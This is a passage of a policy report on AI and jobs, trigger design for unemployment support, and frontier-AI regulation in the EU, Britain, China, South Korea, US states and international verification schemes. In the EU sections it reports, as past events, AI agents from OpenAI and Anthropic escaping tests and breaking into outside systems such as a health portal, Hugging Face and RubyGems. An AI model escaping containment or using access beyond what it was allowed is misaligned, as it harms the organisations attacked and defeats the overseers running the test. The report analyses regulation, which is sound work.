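*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, gives the best-known estimate of the damage. It compares white-collar employment with what it would have been if the 2005–19 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the totals as about 31.9 million actual jobs and 33.4 million expected, a shortfall of 1.5 million. The entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

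The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the trend line. There would be no shortfall if annual growth in white-collar employment after 2019 would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point below that trend anyway. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. These figures are firmer because they don't depend on a trend line, but they can't identify the cause either.

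*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives a more detailed picture, using payroll records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. This is a relative measure. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had fallen by about 11%.

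Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines came mainly from reduced hiring and from occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported a 16% relative decline.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found little effect. They used the government's monthly household survey to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

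These results conflict less than they appear to. Unemployment figures don't count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment had fallen by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's data, so it could miss a moderate effect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys and shrinks when they control for education.

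Slower hiring also affects people who already have a career. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed commentary, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs at a faster rate.

### Separating AI from other causes

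The main alternative explanation to AI is rising interest rates. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. That timing fits the rise in interest rates better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap between more and less exposed occupations persisted when they controlled for exposure to interest rates, though some of it appeared before generative AI. Higher rates may well explain how the decline started, but they seem a poorer explanation for a gap that was still widening in mid-2026.

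A planning body could do better than outside researchers by collecting data on adoption. If it knew the month each large firm started using AI for customer service, it could compare the change in hiring at that firm with the change at similar firms that had not yet started. Firms that adopt early may differ in other ways, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be far more informative than asking whether an occupation is exposed to AI in theory.

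### Building scenarios

Planners can't wait for economists to settle these questions, so they need scenarios that show what each plausible future would require. Anthropic has outlined three levels of disruption to American jobs. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that such a loss could take only four years. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that 6 million to 16 million workers may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade.

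One in five of today's 31.9 million white-collar jobs is about 6.4 million, which is close to McKinsey's lower figure. But the change is much faster in Anthropic's scenario, which implies 1.6 million lost jobs a year, compared with 600,000 moves a year under McKinsey's lower figure. If every affected worker drew $400 a week for 26 weeks, the annual cost would be about $17 billion in Anthropic's scenario and $6 billion in McKinsey's. The workers affected also differ, since McKinsey expects most of the decline in lower-paid office support, retail and transport jobs. A public body should publish its own scenarios, because Anthropic sells the technology and McKinsey sells advice about it.

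### Setting triggers in advance

A trigger is a rule that starts a measure automatically when a statistic crosses a set level. It saves time, because Congress may take months to agree on help after the damage is obvious. The United States already has a trigger in its extended benefits programme of 1970, which gives unemployed people in a state up to 13 more weeks of payments. The payments start when the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. A fall in hiring among young professionals would probably never activate it.

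Different measures need different triggers, because they help different people.

| Measure | What it does | A suitable trigger | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment insurance | Extends weekly payments | Rising unemployment in exposed occupations | Graduates who have never had a job |
| Wage insurance | Pays part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job | Falling pay among people who change jobs | People who find no work |
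| Retraining | Pays for courses and living costs | Fewer vacancies in an occupation for a year or more | People who can't spend months studying |
| Income support or public jobs | Provides a minimum income or work | A lasting fall in the share of adults with jobs | People who have jobs but low pay |

Retraining has to start earliest. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential. If a nursing qualification takes two years, a programme that starts when unemployment peaks will produce its first nurses two years after the peak. According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would put full employment ahead of cash payments and use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This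 is close to what the 1966 commission proposed.

### A trigger that fires falsely or too late

Suppose a law extends unemployment insurance when the unemployment rate in occupations exposed to AI has risen over a year by at least 0.5 percentage points more than in other occupations. Each month, a survey reaches 15,000 workers in exposed occupations and 45,000 in others. Unemployment is 4% in both groups, and AI is having no effect.

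The measured gap will still change from month to month because each month's sample is different. The standard error of the gap in one month is √(0.04 × 0.96/15,000 + 0.04 × 0.96/45,000), or about 0.18 percentage points. Comparing two months a year apart multiplies this by √2, to 0.26 points. The trigger then has about a 3% chance of firing by accident in any month and a 29% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

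Averaging three months of data reduces the standard error to 0.15 points, and the chance of a false alarm over the year falls below 1%. But if AI starts to widen the gap by 0.05 points a month in January, the three-month average won't reach 0.5 until November, and the government won't publish that figure until December. Someone who lost a job in January would have used up the usual 26 weeks of benefits in July, five months too early for an extension to continue them without a break.

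Averaging causes only one month of that delay, and the threshold causes the rest. A threshold of 0.3 points would be reached in July, but with about a 2% chance of a false alarm in any given month. That trade-off seems worthwhile for unemployment insurance. If 100,000 people drew an unnecessary 13 weeks of benefits at $400 a week, the mistake would cost $520 million, and the spending would stop when the extension ended. A permanent income floor would cost far more and be much harder to withdraw, so its trigger should only force Congress to vote.

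This trigger would miss a very slow decline. If the gap widened by 0.2 points a year, the annual comparison would show 0.2 every time, and the trigger would fire only by chance, even though the gap would be 0.8 points wider after four years. The existing extended benefits programme has a similar flaw, because payments can stop when unemployment is high but no longer rising. Comparing the gap with a fixed baseline, such as its average before 2022, would solve this.

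Real statistics are also revised after release and can conflict with each other. In early November 2026 the government reported 165,000 new jobs for October and revised the two previous months up by 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). A month later it reported a loss of 6,000 jobs and downward revisions of 78,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.03%. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, also warns that the median length of unemployment, which Kaymak's findings make an obvious candidate for a trigger, is sending a false signal. A sensible rule would require two independent indicators to agree.

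The trigger could also fire because higher interest rates had led software companies to cut jobs. This hardly matters for unemployment insurance, because people who lose their jobs need income whatever the cause. The cause matters more for retraining, because a job lost in a downturn may come back. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, required officials to certify that imports were the cause before anyone got help. A similar rule for AI would delay payments while officials tried to work out whether AI had caused the losses, a question that economists with millions of payroll records have not yet answered.

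### Workforce provisions in the bills

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 has the most detailed American plan for this work. It would create an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to analyse AI's effects regularly and plan for different scenarios, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The department could hire up to 20 AI experts. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have a year to add or improve survey questions about AI, and AI companies could voluntarily share anonymised data on how workplaces use their products.

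The Labor Department would also publish yearly employment forecasts for at least 15 "AI-sensitive" occupations, looking two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so if the forecasts were well calibrated, about six in every 15 results should fall outside their range. A public archive would record how accurate the forecasts turned out to be. The archive is one of the best ideas in the draft, because having to publish its mistakes would make it harder for the department to issue vague forecasts.

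The draft's disclosure rule is weaker. Under existing law, large employers must normally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The draft would also require them to state whether AI was a "substantial factor", estimate the percentage of the losses it caused and describe any retraining they had offered. But a firm with 1,000 employees that loses 15% of them each year to resignations and retirements could cut 150 jobs in a year by not replacing them, and it would report nothing. Since most of the evidence points to reduced hiring, the rule would miss the main effect. Employers could also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing.

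The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, comes closer. It would make large companies and federal agencies report each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill. The last figure is the most useful but also the easiest to get wrong, because managers rarely record why they didn't advertise a vacancy.

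Neither the Great American AI Act draft nor the FRONTIER Act would pay displaced workers. The draft would have the Labor Department study a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" within 12 months and report on other options, such as changes to unemployment insurance. The FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors took from a different part of the draft, does not address employment. Congress could at least require the study to recommend specific triggers and test them against past data, including the 2008 recession and the hiring slowdown since 2022.

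Few of these proposals make a planning body responsible for disruption outside work. The 1964 commission had a much broader mandate and used it to make recommendations on health care, housing and pollution. That breadth made its report more interesting but probably less useful to legislators looking for bills to pass.

### One body or two

The draft would put model testing in the Commerce Department and workforce planning in the Labor Department. Britain made a similar choice in January 2026, when it set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit, separate from the AI Security Institute, to monitor the labour market.

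The best argument for having a single body license AI systems and plan for job losses is early warning. A licensing authority would see a model months before release. If testers found that it could do most of a bookkeeper's work, planners could prepare before the first firm bought it, whereas payroll data would show the effect only after hiring had fallen. Developers would also deal with only one agency.

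A body responsible for both licensing AI systems and planning for job losses would come under pressure to use licences to protect employment. If a safe model threatened 200,000 accounting jobs in an election year, officials could delay it by asking for one more safety test, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the real reason. An agency that had approved the model would also have a motive to play down the job losses that followed.

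Labour statistics need protection from politics. The 1966 commission warned that leaving all forecasting to the government risked the "suppression of forecasts for political ends". In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. If a labour statistic triggered billions of dollars in benefits, a president would have an even stronger reason to try to influence it, so the agency that calculates it should have no other business with the White House or AI companies.

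A separate labour body is therefore the better choice, provided the licensing authority must share what it learns. The law could require the authority to brief the labour body confidentially whenever a model passes a set level on tests of ordinary office work. The briefing would give enough detail to identify the occupations affected, but nothing that would help a rival copy the model. The labour body could then publish a warning about those occupations on the day the model goes on sale.

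## How other countries and American states regulate advanced AI

The European Union, China, South Korea and three American states have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. Only China requires companies to get official clearance before offering a new AI service to the public. The others let developers release models without it, and rely on documents, incident reports and the threat of penalties.

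### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, according to a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. CSIS notes that in May 2026 Epoch AI's list had about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26. The European threshold therefore covers about six times as many models as the usual American one.

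The Act describes these duties only briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could excuse many developers.

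The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health portal, the Australian government waited about three months to be told. If the portal had been European, the company would probably have had five days to tell the Commission.

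The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers it has had since 2 August 2026 as an escalating sequence. The Office starts by demanding documents. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can then require the developer to comply with the law, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the case.

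The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company would owe that much for a single violation only if it defied an emergency order for 150 days.

These legal powers are strong, but the AI Office had only 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The Office also enforces only part of the Act. The rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

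### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman told a journalist who asked about OpenAI's escaped agents that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

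OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The Office considered these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

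OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, so a formal case would begin about five months later at the earliest. The American government acted against Fable 5 within three days. The European process gives a company much more opportunity to respond, but it is far too slow for an emergency. The Commission's record with social media suggests that penalties could take much longer. The Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

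A missing incident report may give the Office an easier case, because it is much simpler to prove that a company failed to send a report than that it assessed a risk badly. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software components. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required.

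### The argument over the research exemption

The Act, as quoted by Apollo Research, does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The breaches at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's model attacked all happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them.

The Commission told Tech Policy Press that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The duty to notify supports this view, because a developer often knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations long before the model goes on sale. But requiring a developer to report a model does not necessarily give the Commission a say in how the developer tests it. Soares quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who calls the Act "product legislation",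 centered on when a product goes on sale.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly fits an agent that escapes and breaks into another company, even though the agent is operating in the real world. The exemption should matter less if a model was already on sale when the developer tested it, so the Commission's case may depend on which models were involved.

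Even if the European Commission wins the argument, its strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, achieves nothing if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and is using another. He suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem. The EU should add that power to the AI Act and make the exemption end once a test affects someone else's systems. Otherwise the Act, like a licence that covers only release, will leave a gap in the regulation of unreleased models.

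### Britain

Britain has one of the world's most capable testing institutes, the AI Security Institute, but no law requiring anyone to cooperate with it. The institute cannot demand documents, fine a company or delay a release. Other British regulators can punish a developer for misusing personal data or, in some cases, for illegal content, but none can block a model because it is dangerous.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It has been in government since then but has not passed them. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first and plans to pursue them through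 a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Parliament could pass a short law now that gave the institute a right to test frontier models before their release in Britain. Such a law seems unlikely to conflict with any worthwhile international principles. If Britain starts drafting a bill only after a year of negotiations, the bill may not take effect until 2029. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because most frontier developers are American and a company that resented a British law might share less with the institute. But the EU already imposes duties on American companies that want European customers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

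### China

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company whose generative service is open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company submits its assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials usually test the service themselves before sending the file to Beijing, and the process often takes months. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after officials had cleared it.

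Companies have to wait for officials to accept their file, so this procedure, which the regulations call "filing", is in effect a licensing requirement. China therefore has the closest thing to a licensing system for advanced AI. An app built on a registered model goes through a lighter procedure, similar to the one ControlAI proposes for applications.

The main purpose is to control content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Testers ask at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. A service could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That error rate may be tolerable for insults, but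 it would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen.

By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed registration. In June 2025, the CAC reported that the first stage of its campaign against AI misuse, including unregistered services, had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Chinese developers still produce the best open-weight models, which shows that a government can make companies wait for clearance without destroying a competitive industry.

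The record is much less useful for judging whether licensing prevents catastrophes. Registration applies only to public services, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without clearance. The developer can also publish the weights, and anyone can then run the model without the registered service's filters. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models showed that users can easily defeat the safeguards that remain in the model itself.

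### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria on how advanced and risky they are. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The developer does not need the ministry's approval before releasing the system. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea for officials to contact.

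The ministry can demand information, inspect a company's premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum is about 75,000 times higher. Under the Act, a developer that neglects the safety duties on the largest systems faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The ministry also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

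A fine of $20,000 will not deter a company that spends billions on AI, so the Act's effectiveness depends on the ministry's orders and on companies' wish to keep selling in South Korea. When the Act began, officials said that no Korean model had reached the compute threshold, so that rule had little immediate effect on the country's own developers.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. None of these laws requires a licence. In California and New York, the main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model.

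Developers must also report serious incidents. New York allows 72 hours, while California and Illinois normally allow 15 days, and all three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and it keeps those summaries confidential.

The states differ more on outside checks. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring third-party evaluation but dropped the requirement, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept its requirement for an independent audit, but the developer pays the auditor, as under the FRONTIER Act. Bullock notes that the Illinois law also gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules that might keep auditors strict.

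AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But this approach lets a company promise very little. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a barebones framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

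The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for the company that takes in $50 billion a year. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeat violations. A public lawsuit by a state attorney general would probably worry a company of that size more than the fine.

### The dispute over pre-emption

Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration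 still needs Congress or the courts to override one.

The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law does, not just its wording. The Supreme Court has struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state ban on *selling* an unsafe model could count as an order to its developer. The draft would almost certainly also have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

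Existing state laws differ too little to make a strong argument for pre-emption. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually meet the deadlines in all three states. The argument would be much stronger if states began to require different tests or refused to accept one another's audits. Licensing is a job for the federal government because a state agency would struggle to hire virologists or get classified intelligence.

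The SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills would set a minimum standard that states could exceed, whereas the June draft would have set a maximum. Bargaining power probably explains much of the change. In June, Republicans would support federal safety rules only if those rules pre-empted state law. After the midterms, Democrats had little reason to offer that concession at the start of negotiations.

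Democrats also have a good policy reason to oppose federal pre-emption of state AI laws. States have passed such laws much more easily than Congress has, so a ban on new state rules could leave the country with a 2026 framework long after advances in AI have made it outdated. But Democrats will still need Republican votes, so pre-emption will probably return as part of a deal. Bullock would accept a narrow version that replaced state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting with stronger federal ones. Congress should go no further, and should let each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement is working.

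### The regimes compared

| | Who is covered | What developers submit | Approval before release | Who inspects | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Notification, risk assessments, incident reports | No | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Britain | Nobody, by law | Whatever developers choose to share | No | AI Security Institute, by agreement | None specific to frontier models |
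| China | Public generative services that could influence opinion | Security assessment, test questions, blocked keywords | Yes, in practice | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| South Korea | Systems above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Results of risk management | No | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| California, New York, Illinois | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | No | Private auditor in Illinois; no routine inspection in California | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |

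## National bodies and proposals for international control

A licensing authority in Washington could not order a developer in Hangzhou to stop a training run. The EU partly addresses this problem by regulating any model sold in Europe, but its rules don't cover a model that a foreign developer keeps for its own research. Such a model could still cause harm across borders if it escaped or helped someone make a pathogen. Opponents of licensing add that strict rules in one country might increase the danger, because developers could move to a more lenient country or lose their lead to foreign rivals, usually Chinese ones.

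### The competition objection

Most advanced chips are in the United States, which makes moving abroad harder. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China roughly 15%.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate its power capacity, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate the chips inside. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

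An American developer trying to escape a licence would therefore struggle to find enough chips in China. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a third country that sets itself up as a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Such a country would need chips from the same few suppliers, whose governments would have good reason to refuse.

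Losing the lead to a rival is a more serious worry. At the chip speed assumed in earlier examples, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days and Colossus 2 in less than three, but the longer training time would not make a dangerous model safer. The fourteenfold gap in computing power also equals about 30 months of efficiency gains at the rate Epoch AI estimated, yet *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) already places China at the frontier of the global model race.

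Part of the explanation may be that Chinese companies rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimates this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The host country's laws apply to those chips, so requiring cloud providers there to report very large customers would reveal some Chinese training runs that an American licence could not cover.

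American export policy probably affects this race more than a short licensing review would. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The competition objection is therefore weak against a review of a few weeks, but much stronger against an open-ended pause like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would give foreign developers time to catch up.

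### An inspectorate like the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it relies on national bodies to do most of the accounting. Under the agreements described in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), each state must maintain its own system to account for and control its nuclear material. The state declares what it has, and inspectors then count items such as fuel assemblies, take their own measurements and compare the results with the declaration and the operator's records, as *Nuclear Engineering International* explains.

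Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. A country could take part only if its national body knew where the large clusters of chips were and which training runs used them. The FRONTIER Act's registry would cover neither, so it would give the United States little to declare to the agency.

Belfield argues that training a frontier model requires huge, expensive and visible equipment, in reply to critics who object that AI is intangible software. This suggests that inspectors could find a data centre, but they would also need to know what its chips had been used for. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Inspectors can also count chips, but a chip used to train a dangerous model looks the same as one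 used to answer customers' questions.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would check whether a country's rules met international standards and whether its regulator enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries.

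Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee air safety, and the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* gives a country a failing rating, Category 2, if, for example, it lacks the laws to certify and oversee its airlines. Britain would fail a similar test for AI today because its AI Security Institute has no statutory basis, and the United States might fail too.

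The main difficulty is that small countries would work hard to keep their access to the American market, but few would ban American software if Congress failed to pass a licensing law. Customs officials would also struggle to tell which goods were made with AI from an uncertified country, since a company could use a foreign model to design a product without leaving any trace in it. Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so certification would miss some of the most worrying projects.

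### A non-proliferation agreement and Belfield's combination

The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would apply the same idea to advanced AI chips. Members would give each chip a unique identity, record its owner and location, and refuse large sales to countries that the International AI Agency had not found compliant. Chips become outdated quickly, so a country could not easily stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

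National agencies would still decide on each export licence. Existing American chip controls depend on officials being able to detect smuggling and check what buyers do with the chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls provide no way to do either. China also makes its own chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye, so refusing to sell to China would slow its developers without stopping them.

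Belfield combines four institutions: national regulation, the inspectorate, the chip agreement and a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would run frontier training at secure sites. The first three fit together well, because national regulators would supply the declarations, inspectors would check them and access to chips would reward compliance. The joint project is harder to defend, because the American government would promote it while its own regulator decided whether to license it, a conflict like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

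Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on ever larger training runs, and concedes that the plan would be much less attractive otherwise. Anthropic's success with training runs below 10^26 operations already makes that assumption look doubtful.

| Design | What a national body would have to do | What a country would lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Declare chips and training runs; admit inspectors | Other countries' trust, and whatever sanctions they agreed |
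| Certification | Pass an audit of its laws, staff and enforcement | Trade in products that use AI, and possibly chips |
| Non-proliferation agreement | Track every advanced chip; control exports | Imports of advanced chips |
| Belfield's combination | All of the above, and oversee a project its own government supports | Chips and a share in the joint project |

### An inspector checks a training run

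Suppose the United States has joined an inspection agreement, and its licensing authority declares the model from the licensing example, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 chips over 69 days. The site has 60,000 chips, and according to the declaration, the other 10,000 were used to answer customers' questions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspector's job into checking the declared work and looking for undeclared work.

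The inspector first has to establish that the developer trained the model as it claimed. If the developer saved a checkpoint every ten minutes, the run would have about 10,000 segments. The inspector could rerun a random sample of them with the declared data and code and check whether each produced the next checkpoint. If the developer had faked 5% of the segments, 60 reruns would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). But each segment used 50,000 chips for ten minutes. On a secure cluster of 512 chips, the largest that the Federation of American Scientists memo proposes, 60 reruns would take about 41 days. The inspector would need a bigger cluster or would have to start the reruns during training.

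The inspector must also confirm that the model meets the agreed rules. Repeating the authority's trial with human volunteers would take too long, but the inspector could review the trial's records and rerun the automated tests. A hardware feature called confidential computing lets the inspector test a model without seeing the model or revealing the test to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic, though Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could defeat current versions.

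To look for a second, secret training run at the same site, the inspector could use power meters to estimate how many operations the chips performed. In 69 days, 60,000 chips could perform 1.44 × 10^26 operations. If the estimate were off by 5%, the developer could hide about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and American thresholds. At a site as large as Colossus 2, the same 5% would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, enough to hide a run bigger than the declared one. The largest sites therefore need much more precise accounting.

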